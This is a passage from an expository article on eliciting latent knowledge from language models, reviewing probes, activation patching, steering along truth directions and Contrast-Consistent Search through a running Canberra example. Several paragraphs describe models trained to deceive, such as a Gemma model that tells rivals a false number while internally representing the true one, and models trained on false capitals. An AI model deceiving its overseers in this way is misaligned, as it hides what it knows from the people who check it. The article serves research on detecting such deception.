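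Graded evidence tests something that a single reading can't reveal. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen 20 in 40 may both give heads a probability of 0.5. Starting with no idea of the coin's bias, an ideal observer who has seen $k$ heads in $n$ tosses should predict heads with probability

$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

One more head should raise the first person's estimate to 0.6 and the second's to only 0.51. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the number of new observations that a belief is worth its weight. They gave nine open models a set of old tosses with a share $\pi$ of heads, followed by $m$ new tosses with a share $\kappa$, and fitted

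$$p_{\text{after}} = c + a\,\pi + S\,\kappa, \qquad w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

The weight $w$ is large when the old evidence still counts for much more than the new. For an ideal observer, 64 old tosses have a weight of 64. In the models, 64 tosses had a weight between 20 and 53 when the prompt listed every toss, and between 9 and 151 when a sentence gave only the totals. Larger models were no closer to 64. When three of the models first wrote down the counts and reasoned from them, the weight was 58 to 67 in both formats. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also had weights near 64 in both formats.

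Li and colleagues argue that the open models store an answer without the evidence behind it, and go back to the text to judge how strong that evidence is. To support this, they changed activations in two 8-billion-parameter models so that the models gave the answer that a different record of tosses would have produced. Sixteen new tosses removed most of the change, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. In a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, which has a different architecture, the change held up about as well as an ordinary belief. These results concern beliefs formed from a prompt. The model has no text to go back to for a fact stored in its weights, so the fact's resistance to new evidence may not reflect how much evidence the model saw in training.

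A graded test of the Canberra reading could start with an anonymous rumour that the government had moved to Melbourne, then add a newspaper article, an official announcement and several independent reports. The control prompts would contain the same reports, each followed by a credible statement that it was a hoax. A reading that reflects knowledge should fall as each report is added and recover in the controls. A reading that reflects a fixed prior would not change in either set of prompts. If the reading fell equally in both, it would depend on the words of the reports and not on whether they were true.

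## Causal use in later computation

Even if a middle layer's reading responds to evidence, later layers might not use it. Harding's use condition and Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of the same name both exclude such an unused representation. To test for use, a researcher has to change an activation directly and observe the downstream effects.

### Readable but unused

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with one extra neuron. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female, but nothing later in the model depends on it. The enlarged model gives the same outputs as the original on every input, yet a probe could read gender from that neuron perfectly. A neuron that recorded whether a statement is true could likewise have no effect on the model's outputs.

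Real models can represent truth before they learn to use that representation in their answers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested open models on true and false statements, some of them containing "not". Linear probes detected truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models gave poor answers about negated statements. Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, corrected those answers. To locate the change, Laubrock copied activations between the base and post-trained versions of four models. By the middle layers, the correction was in the tokens after the statement, where the model turns what it has read into an answer. In earlier layers, the representation of the statement also contributed, strongly in one model.

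### Deleting a direction

The simplest intervention removes the part of an activation that lies along the probe's direction. If $\hat v$ is that direction scaled to length one, then

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

After this, every statement has a value of zero along $\hat v$, so the original probe can no longer separate true statements from false ones. If the output also changes, the model was relying on something along that direction.

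Deleting any direction can damage a model's performance, so the test needs a control. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) deleted a direction linked to derailed responses. Derailed responses fell from 21 in 50 to 9 in 50, compared with 19 in 50 when a random direction was deleted. The study deleted the direction at all 80 layers because later layers could otherwise have written it back. A stricter control is to delete a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels, which *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) did alongside random directions. That study found a direction that separated repeated from non-repeated items in a small model whose accuracy was below chance. If the direction had caused the errors, deleting it should have improved accuracy, but accuracy fell further.

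Even with good controls, deleting one direction doesn't test whether the model needs the information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, explains why with an activation that stores the same value $y$ twice, $h = (y, y)$. Suppose the researcher deletes the first copy, which is the one the probe reads. The output collapses if later layers also read that copy, but doesn't change if they read the second. Either way, the second copy remains, and a newly trained probe would find it.

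In Jiang's experiments with small sequence models, deleting the probe's direction from a transformer that counted nested brackets reduced its accuracy by almost a third, but a new probe still scored 100%. In a pretrained model tracking whether a string contained an odd number of 1s, the same deletion lowered accuracy by only 0.02%. The model lost almost all its accuracy, however, when Jiang kept training new probes and deleting their directions until no linear probe could beat chance, so the small initial drop did not show that the model did not use the information. Averaged over tasks, repeated deletion reduced the accuracy of the two main pretrained models by 71% and 89%, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%.

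The probe also worked best several layers after the layer where deleting a direction did the most damage. A researcher who tests the Canberra reading by deleting only one direction, and only at the probe's best layer, could easily miss that the model uses it. Deleting directions repeatedly is a better test of whether the model needs the information, although it would not remove information stored in a non-linear form.

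### Replacing an activation

Another intervention, activation patching, copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a simple example. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", saves an activation, and puts it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", that activation matters for recalling where landmarks are.

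Marks and Tegmark used patching to find where LLaMA-2-13B represents truth. Their prompt gave two statements about cities, each labelled true or false, and ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second prompt replaced Chicago with Toronto, which makes the last statement true. They copied one vector at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how far the output moved from "FALSE" toward "TRUE". The vectors at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt had large effects. Those at the end of the prompt already decoded to words like "true", so they contained the model's answer. Marks and Tegmark concentrated on the vectors at the end of the statement, which seemed to sum up whether it was true.

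Patching has the advantage of using an activation that the model produced itself. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites the argument that overwriting activations with zeros or averages takes a model too far from states it could reach. The control is to patch from another prompt with the same truth value. If copying from one true statement to another changes the answer as much as copying between a true statement and a false one, the effect has little to do with truth.

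The direction of patching determines what it tests. Copying an activation from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one tests whether that activation is sufficient to produce "TRUE". Copying in the other direction tests whether the replaced activation is necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) shows how the two tests can disagree. If a model needs both components A and B to answer correctly, breaking either one ruins the answer, but when both are broken, repairing only one doesn't restore it. If either component is enough on its own, repairing one restores the answer, but breaking one has no effect because the other still works.

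The Canberra prompt could be a case of the second kind. Suppose the model outputs "false" if either the middle layer's answer is false or the copying heads favour "false". Because the heads already favour "false", changing the middle layer's answer from true to false wouldn't alter the output, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model never uses that answer. Silencing those heads first, as Halawi and colleagues did, would show whether the middle layer's answer affects the output when the heads don't already determine it.

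### Shifting along a truth direction

Shifting adds a multiple of a direction to an activation to make the model treat a false statement as true, or a true one as false. Marks and Tegmark's 2023 experiments with LLaMA-2 are still a useful example of this test. They used fixed templates to write simple, uncontroversial statements that placed cities in countries, translated Spanish words, or compared numbers. Some datasets contained the same statements negated with "not", or two statements joined by "and" or "or". Another dataset, "likely", contained passages that made no factual claims, each ending with either the most likely next word according to a LLaMA model or the hundredth most likely.

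They expected the difference between the average true and average false vectors to work better for editing than a direction from logistic regression, the usual way of training a probe. If some other feature overlaps with truth, logistic regression tilts its direction away from that feature to separate the examples more cleanly, so the direction is no longer the one that encodes truth.

The researchers scaled each direction so that, as measured by the probe, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. They applied it at the end of a statement about a Spanish word, in a prompt that asked for the label "TRUE" or "FALSE". The directions came from other subjects, so this also tested whether their effects carried over to a new one.

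To score an edit, let $PD$ be the average of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$, with $PD^+$ for true statements, $PD^-$ for false ones, and $PD^-_*$ for false ones after the edit. The normalised indirect effect is

$$NIE = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

Suppose false statements average −0.6, true ones 0.8, and edited false ones 0.45. Then

$$NIE = \frac{0.45 - (-0.6)}{0.8 - (-0.6)} = \frac{1.05}{1.4} = 0.75$$

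The edit has closed three quarters of the gap. A score of 0 means the edit had no effect, and 1 means the model labels the edited statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. In this example, an edit has to score more than 0.43 for the average to favour "TRUE".

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) uses a similar score but divides by the distance to complete certainty, $1 - PD^-$. The same edit would score 0.66 on this scale, so results on the two scales can't be compared directly. The study found that a base model's truth direction worked almost as well in its post-trained versions as their own truth directions did.

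Some of Marks and Tegmark's results were:

| Training statements | Method | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
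| "Larger than" | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| "Likely" text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The two methods were about equally accurate at classifying the Spanish statements. Yet in the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of means from the cities dataset closed 77% of the gap, while logistic regression closed only 13%. In one comparison, adding "smaller than" statements made probes more accurate on the Spanish statements but reduced the effect in the smaller model from 0.71 to 0.26. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the choice of method mattered much less.

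The most troubling result is in the last row, where a direction that separates likely text from unlikely text made false statements look true about as well as some of the truth directions did, even though probes trained on this text often failed to classify true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish dataset. The truth directions from cities did much better at making true statements look false, so likelihood doesn't explain all the results. But a rise in $P(\text{TRUE})$ isn't enough to show that an edit has changed whether the model represents the statement as true. A direction for likely text is also a stricter control than a random direction of equal length, because it tests a specific alternative explanation.

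An intervention that fails to change the output proves even less. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained models on a game in which the prompt contains a secret number, 0 or 1. The model earns a reward for giving an ally the right number and a rival the wrong one. After training, Gemma-2-9B gave rivals the wrong number every time, while a probe recovered the right one perfectly. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

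Gemma must have used the right number, because it couldn't reliably give the wrong one otherwise. The probe had found a direction that predicted the number well but gave poor control over the answer. When Jayabahu only instructed Gemma to deceive rivals, the probe that was better at predicting the number again gave weaker control. On trials where the number was 1, pushing along its direction moved the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52%. A probe trained only on conversations with allies, which got the number wrong in conversations with rivals, moved the share between 16% and 93%. Jayabahu warns that these pushes were the same on every trial, so even a large effect might only be a bias toward one answer. The sign of an effect can also mislead, as it did when the effect of Lampinen and colleagues' steering reversed after a conversation.

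The three interventions therefore support different conclusions:

| Intervention | What a change in output shows | Control | Why there might be no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a direction | The output depended on something along it | Delete random directions, equal in number | Another copy of the information remains |
| Replace an activation | The difference between two activations matters in this prompt | Copy from a statement with the same truth value | Something else already settles the answer |
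| Shift along a direction | The push is enough to produce the new answer | Push equally far in a random direction, and the opposite way | The direction is a poor way to control the feature |

*From Directions to Cones* (2025) combines two of these tests. Adding a truth direction to false statements should change the model's answer from "No" to "Yes", and deleting it from true statements should change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The second prediction requires an extra assumption, because a model that had lost all information about truth might be undecided or might answer "Yes" to everything.

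### Edits that create the effect they measure

An intervention can change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues showed how this happens when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole activation. Patching from run A into run B along a direction $v$ gives

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two activations' values along $v$. Now suppose that $v$ is a blend of two unrelated directions:

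$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}})$$

The disconnected direction separates the two prompts but has no influence on the output. The dormant direction could change the output but has the same value in both prompts. Let A be a true statement with the values (1, 0) along these two directions, and B a false one with (−1, 0). Patching A's value along the blend $v$ into B turns B into (0, 1). The dormant direction now has a value it had in neither run, and the output changes. The model's normal computation never uses $v$ to carry the truth of the statement from one layer to the next, but the patch makes it look as if it does.

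Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2, in a feed-forward network that earlier work had shown to contribute almost nothing to the task. They found the same effect in factual recall, and argue that it explains why researchers can make a model output a new fact by editing weights that don't seem to store the old one. To test a direction, they remove its disconnected part and patch again. If the direction is genuine, the effect should survive.

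In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this check also rejects good directions. Makelov and colleagues' own toy network copies a number from input to output through one hidden unit. Patching that unit from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 correctly gives 5. Removing the part that the check counts as disconnected lowers the result to 1.8, so the only unit that carries the number fails the check. Wu, Geiger and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the patches produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time in a model that does the task correctly 91.6% of the time.

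Wu and colleagues are right that failing the check doesn't prove a direction is spurious, and they regard these pathways as facts about the network worth discovering. But tests for latent knowledge are meant to identify what produced an answer in an ordinary run, and a pathway that becomes active only when a researcher intervenes can't have produced it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) adds that such hidden pathways are sometimes harmless, so finding one isn't enough to dismiss a result.

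The problem can also occur without dormant directions. In *Parasite Features*, a linear mapping joins a direction that only distinguishes inputs to another that the model normally uses to control its output. Patching then makes it seem that the first direction controls the output. The researchers found such false links in real models performing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that behaving correctly under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be faithful.

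A very large patching effect is a warning sign. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared patching a learned direction with patching the whole activation. In a small Qwen model judging film reviews, patching one direction moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole activation. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of separate parts add up to the effect of the whole, so the rest of the activation must have had an opposite effect about twice as large as the whole activation's. Most of the excess came from training the direction to maximize its effect, and disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the natural effect instead.

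Marks and Tegmark calculated their directions from activations without looking at the effect on outputs, so the directions are less prone to this problem. Their score, the NIE, also has a natural ceiling. A value of 1.03 is unremarkable, but a value of 3 would mean that the edit had a larger effect than any true statement does.

### Mappings that fit any algorithm

A broader objection applies to methods that look for a whole algorithm inside a model. A researcher might propose that the model first computes whether a statement is true and then selects a label. The researcher then looks for a mapping between activations and these two steps, such that changing the activations mapped to a step has the same result as changing that step in the algorithm. Researchers who find such a mapping often say that the model implements the algorithm.

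In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping can be any reversible function, finding one that matches a network to an algorithm doesn't show that the network uses that algorithm. Under fairly weak assumptions, such a mapping exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information in the input and that, for any given output, each layer has some activation that produces it. They also tested small language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". With a flexible enough mapping, even models with random weights, which couldn't do the task, matched the algorithm 100% of the time.

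This is the same problem as with an overpowered probe, because the mapping can perform the computation instead of the model. But the theorem shows only that a mapping exists for known inputs. It doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the mapping from limited data or that it would work on new statements, and it doesn't apply to linear mappings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends the general approach and notes that nobody had yet found a pretrained language model with a non-linear representation that played a causal role. If such representations are rare, researchers lose little by requiring linear mappings. However, linear mappings can still produce false links, as the agreement and addition cases show.

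Researchers have little opportunity to overfit in this way if they fix a single truth direction before the intervention and test it on new subjects. If they learn a more flexible mapping for the Canberra prompt, they should run the same search on an untrained copy of the model, as they would for a probe.

### MechELK's verification stage

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, try to build a causal test into a method for eliciting latent knowledge. The method first breaks activations into many separate features and picks those that differ most between the correct answer and the wrong ones. A "Verify" stage then keeps only features that influence the output. For a feature with direction $v_i$, it calculates a Causal Knowledge Score,

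$$CKS = \frac{P(y^* \mid h + \epsilon v_i) - P(y^* \mid h - \epsilon v_i)}{2\epsilon}$$

where $y^*$ is the correct answer and $\epsilon$ is a small push. Features that score above 0.15 count as genuine knowledge. Finally, the method pushes the model along a weighted sum of these features and records its new answer.

Checking for influence improves on probing alone. In Llama-3-8B, dropping the Verify stage lowered accuracy on questions about common misconceptions from 82.3% to 76.1% and almost doubled the rate of false positives. But the test is too easy to pass. At the paper's setting of $\epsilon = 0.1$, a feature passes if pushing it one way rather than the other changes the probability of the right answer by only 0.03. For a question about Australia's capital, any feature that slightly favours the word "Canberra" could pass, whether or not the model connects it with Australia.

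*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a deletion test on 116 prompts that a model answered correctly. Deleting the direction for the first word of the right answer made the answer disappear in 99 cases, compared with 3 for a random direction. The paper calls this a check on its instrument, not a finding about the model, because removing a word's direction should remove the word.

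A more serious problem is that MechELK uses the correct answer to choose the features, to verify them and to set the direction of the final push. If the model then outputs "Canberra", the answer may have come from the method rather than the model. A fair control would run the whole procedure with "Sydney" in place of the correct answer. If "Sydney" passed as often as "Canberra", the score would measure how easily researchers can steer the model rather than what it knows. Park and colleagues report neither this control nor one with random directions.

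MechELK also offers a proof that any feature passing the test implies latent knowledge. The proof shows that a small push raises the probability of the right answer, then concludes that some larger push would make it the most probable answer. That doesn't follow, because the probability could rise from 1% to 2% and stop. The reported figures are also inconsistent. The summary gives an average accuracy of 84.7% and a lead of 6.2 points over Contrast-Consistent Search, but the main results average 83.4% with a lead of 9.4 points. MechELK is therefore weak evidence that anyone can verify latent knowledge causally, and it can't be used on questions whose answers the overseers don't know.

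### An answer that later layers overwrite

In the Canberra case, the middle-layer answer may have no effect on the output even if the model knows the fact. Later layers could cancel the answer before anything uses it, or the copied labels could determine the output first. A null result would therefore show only that the model didn't use the fact in this answer, not that it doesn't know it. Separate experiments are needed to distinguish these two explanations from a lack of knowledge.

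A probe shows that an outside observer can read the answer, but the model's later layers might not be able to. To check, a researcher could copy the middle-layer vector at the end of the Canberra statement in the mislabelled prompt into a neutral prompt that asks whether a statement is true. If the model outputs "true", and outputs "false" when the vector comes from a statement about Sydney, its later layers can use what the middle layer contains. This would not show that they used it in the mislabelled prompt.

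**Use in this answer.** The researcher keeps the mislabelled prompt and shifts the middle-layer representation of the Canberra statement from true to false. The researcher should measure the difference between the "true" and "false" logits, because the output word may stay the same. Suppose "false" leads "true" by 1.0 before the edit and by 1.8 afterwards. The middle-layer answer had then been reducing the lead by 0.8, so the model used that answer, but it was outweighed. If the lead shrank instead, that would suggest a swapped labelling convention. If nothing changed, the researcher should repeat the edit with the copying heads switched off. An effect that appears only then would mean that the answer was in a usable form but the labels had kept it from affecting the output.

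**Use in other tasks.** The mislabelled prompt could continue with a traveller who wants to watch a debate in Australia's parliament and needs to know where to fly. If the model labels the Canberra statement "false" but sends the traveller to Canberra, it can still use the fact for planning in the misleading context. The researcher would then edit the representation of the original statement to see whether the destination changes. If it doesn't, the result would be hard to interpret, since the model could retrieve the fact again from its weights when it reaches the question about flights. Using an invented country would avoid this problem but wouldn't test stored knowledge.

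### Why changing the word "true" is weak evidence

Most truth interventions measure the probability of words such as "true" or "yes". An intervention can raise that probability without changing what the model represents about the statement's subject, such as Australia. The probability of "true" rises whenever the intervention's effect reaches the last layer and partly aligns with the output matrix's row for that word. The intervention might also increase the model's tendency to agree, or make the model treat the statement as more familiar.

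Jayabahu's game rules out the simplest of these explanations. Each prompt assigns the two possible numbers to two randomly chosen letters, and the model answers with a letter, so a push toward one particular output word can't consistently favour one number. The same precaution would help with the Canberra test, where "K" might mean "true" in one prompt and "false" in the next. A general bias toward affirming statements could still pass the test, because the model would choose whichever letter was assigned to "true".

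A choice that depends on the fact is harder to change by accident. If a researcher makes the model treat "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as false, the word "false" does not itself favour one airport over another for a trip to the country's parliament. To change the destination, the edit has to affect whatever the model uses to connect capitals, parliaments and travel. Two earlier results are partial evidence that such edits affect later computation. Schouten and colleagues' edits to premises changed a probe's reading of the conclusion, but not a choice. Ravfogel and colleagues pushed the model toward "true" after false sentences, which changed how it completed a later factual sentence, though the push may only have made the model treat the text as more reliable.

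Changes in a model's factual answers don't necessarily carry over to its choices. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) trained models to give false answers about capitals, then tested them on an indirect task in which they had to pick a card from a board. The trained Gemma model picked the card that matched the false fact on 26 of 300 boards, compared with 8 for a version trained on true answers. For Llama, the counts were 3 and 2. Gemma also made many more errors unrelated to the false fact, so some of its increase probably came from general damage. This experiment changed weights, not activations, but a model whose activations were edited could similarly label the Canberra statement "false" and still plan as if it were true.

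The traveller's destination should therefore change from Canberra when the edit makes the model represent the statement as false, and change back when a second edit restores the original representation. Random edits of the same size should not change the destination, and neither should edits toward text that is merely likely rather than true. The edit should also leave choices about other countries unchanged, because an edit that redirected every traveller would have damaged the model's planning in general.

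## Coherence with related beliefs

The traveller example tests only one consequence of the claim that Canberra is Australia's capital. A broader test, based on Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard, takes readings for many related statements and checks whether they are consistent with each other.

### Probability rules for readings

If readings are degrees of belief, they should obey the rules of probability. The simplest rule concerns a claim $A$ and its negation:

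$$P(A) + P(\text{not } A) = 1$$

A reading of 0.9 for Canberra therefore requires 0.1 for the negated statement. When "and" joins two claims, the readings for the parts limit the reading for the whole:

$$\max\{0,\ P(A) + P(B) - 1\} \;\le\; P(A \text{ and } B) \;\le\; \min\{P(A),\ P(B)\}$$

Suppose $P(A)$ is 0.9 and $P(B)$ is 0.8. The probability that both claims are true is at most 0.8, because it can't exceed $P(B)$. It is at least 0.7, because $A$ is false with probability 0.1 and $B$ with probability 0.2, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 0.3.

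A claim also can't be more probable than anything it entails. Since Australia has only one capital, "Canberra is the capital of Australia" entails "Sydney is not the capital of Australia". Readings of 0.9 for the first and 0.6 for the second would be incoherent.

The invented readings below show what these rules can and can't detect:

| Statement | Knows it is Canberra | Word association | Believes it is Sydney |
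|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra is the capital of Australia" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| "Sydney is the capital of Australia" | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

A probe that detects only how often "Canberra" and "Australia" occur together gives the claim the same 0.90 as a probe that detects real knowledge, but its readings for the claim and its negation sum to 1.78 rather than about 1. Coherence is therefore a good test for this kind of prior. It can't detect the error in the last column, where the readings are consistent with one another but the answer is wrong.

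The probe can also be the reason that its readings for a claim and its negation don't sum to 1. Negated sentences may sit in a slightly different region of activation space, which would shift all their readings by a similar amount. A researcher should check whether the sums differ from 1 by a similar amount for every claim before concluding that the model is incoherent.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

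Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used coherence to find a truth direction without labelled answers. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair by adding "Yes" to one copy and "No" to the other, so exactly one of the two texts is true. It then subtracts the average "Yes" vector from each "Yes" text's vector and the average "No" vector from each "No" text's vector, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.

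A linear probe gives the two texts readings $p^+$ and $p^-$. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

$$L = \underbrace{\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p^+,\ p^-\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The first term requires the readings to sum to 1. The second prevents the probe from satisfying that rule by giving 0.5 to everything.

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
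|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first and last rows have the same loss and opposite answers, so CCS can divide questions into two groups but can't identify which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, so CCS could never score below 50%. They also suggested using conjunctions to identify the groups, and Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang did this in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The group in which the probe puts this combined statement is then the false one.

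The confidence term also means that CCS readings aren't degrees of belief. If a model's credence in a claim were 0.6, the accurate probe output for the claim and its negation would be (0.6, 0.4), with a loss of 0.16. Training pushes the probe toward outputs like (0.99, 0.01) instead, because their loss is only 0.0001.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews and common-sense questions. Across five models, its accuracy averaged 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias toward one label. Its accuracy also varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt as that of the models' own answers. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%.

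"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" supports its claim that CCS finds something the output hides with a test much like the Canberra prompt, in which several wrongly answered questions preceded the real one. UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models resisted the misleading examples, so the evidence comes from this one model. CCS also used representations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input before the decoder writes the answer. It may have succeeded because the wrong examples had not yet had their effect at that stage.

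### Why consistency doesn't single out knowledge

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss fits any yes-or-no feature of a question equally well. Let $h$ be 1 if the question contains an even number of letters and 0 otherwise, and set

$$p^+ = h, \qquad p^- = 1 - h$$

The readings sum to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are 0. The probe's total loss is therefore lower than the 0.01 for Canberra, even though the probe carries no information about Australia.

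Their second theorem shows that, for any probe and any list of answers, replacing each reading $p$ with $1 - p$ wherever the probe disagrees with the list leaves the loss unchanged. For example, the Canberra pair (0.9, 0.1) becomes (0.1, 0.9). If a pair doesn't sum to 1, this requires a small correction to the loss so that it treats high and low readings alike. A low loss therefore can't be evidence for one set of answers over another.

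The theorems show that such probes exist, but they don't show that training finds them. A linear probe probably couldn't count letters from a model's activations, so Farquhar and colleagues planted features that it could find. They added "Banana" to half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half, then trained CCS on activations from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy at telling whether reviews were positive fell to 50%, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

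Those words are unlikely to appear in real data, but opinions are common. When each review came with a remark such as "Alice thinks it is positive", the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, Alice classified texts by topic and always misclassified those about companies because she disliked capitalism. The final prompt didn't include her answer. For texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer she would have given and the rest predicted the right one, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

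Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the film-review test might only have detected whether the word in Alice's remark matched the word at the end of the text, so these results don't prove that CCS had found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Either way, the probe had not found the review's sentiment. The model's representations did contain that information, since probes trained on the right answers did well in all the experiments.

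The consistency rule may not be what makes CCS work. Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the differences between paired vectors vary most. The two methods agreed far more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. An earlier analysis had found the simpler method 97% to 98% as effective as CCS, which suggests that most of the success comes from the contrast pairs.

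Burns argued that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect far more such features, because tracking the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. Each of these sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, as can the human simulator that ELK researchers worry about. Adding more consistency rules would remove features like "Banana" but not a well-represented point of view.

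In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with Llama 3.1 and more realistic distractions. Most methods sorted politicians' statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. CCS also relies on having roughly as many true examples as false ones, which a researcher can't guarantee without labels. None of the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested was reliable, including unsupervised methods and probes trained on easy labelled questions.

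### Negated sentences and popular opinion

Probes trained on correct answers can break the negation rule too. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt an earlier method in which small neural networks learn to classify statements as true or false. They trained the probes on three late layers of LLaMA-30B, using statements on several subjects with almost no negations, and tested them on a subject left out of training. They then added labelled negations from one subject, along with the original statements from every subject, and tested the probes on the other subject's negations:

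| Test statements | Original training | With negations added |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | |
| The same kind of facts, negated | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | |
| The same kind of statements, negated | 43–56% | 57–63% |

A probe that ignored "not" entirely would have scored about 18% on the negated facts, because it would be wrong on every fact it had been right about before. The actual scores suggest that the probes took some account of "not", but not nearly enough. The second column is stronger evidence against the probes, because those probes had trained on the un-negated version of every fact in the test.

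CCS did no better on simple sentences paired with their negations. Its loss fell as low as 0.003, but its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. In one layer, the probe, a small neural network, gave un-negated sentences an average score of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01, so it had learned to detect negation. This shortcut would be harder to learn with a linear probe, because subtracting each group's average gives both groups the same average score. But Levinstein and Herrmann tried several set-ups, and none did much better than chance.

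They also argue that better data wouldn't solve the problem, because what most people believe is as consistent as the truth. When most people accept either a claim or its negation, a probe for popular opinion could have a CCS loss of zero.

Popular opinion is less coherent on conjunctions. If 60% of people accept $A$ and 60% accept $B$, as few as 20% may accept both, so the majority could accept each claim and reject "A and B". A test on conjunctions would detect this inconsistency, but it wouldn't rule out the beliefs of one consistent person, and Levinstein and Herrmann's argument requires only one such alternative to remain. They accept that the full set of probability rules would exclude some alternatives to truth, but not nearly enough to leave truth as the only candidate.

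*Probing the Geometry of Truth* disputes their explanation and attributes the failures on negation to the models instead. The study trained four simple kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the same statements negated with "not". The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. In Llama-3.1-8B, they also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though often less well with "or".

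This is good evidence that newer and larger models represent negation more consistently. But the study counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient threshold, and even a perfect AUROC doesn't establish coherence. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to every true statement, 0.95 to every true negation and 0.7 to every false negation. It ranks the negations perfectly, but the scores for a true statement and its negation sum to 1.6 instead of 1.

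### What unsupervised methods can still contribute

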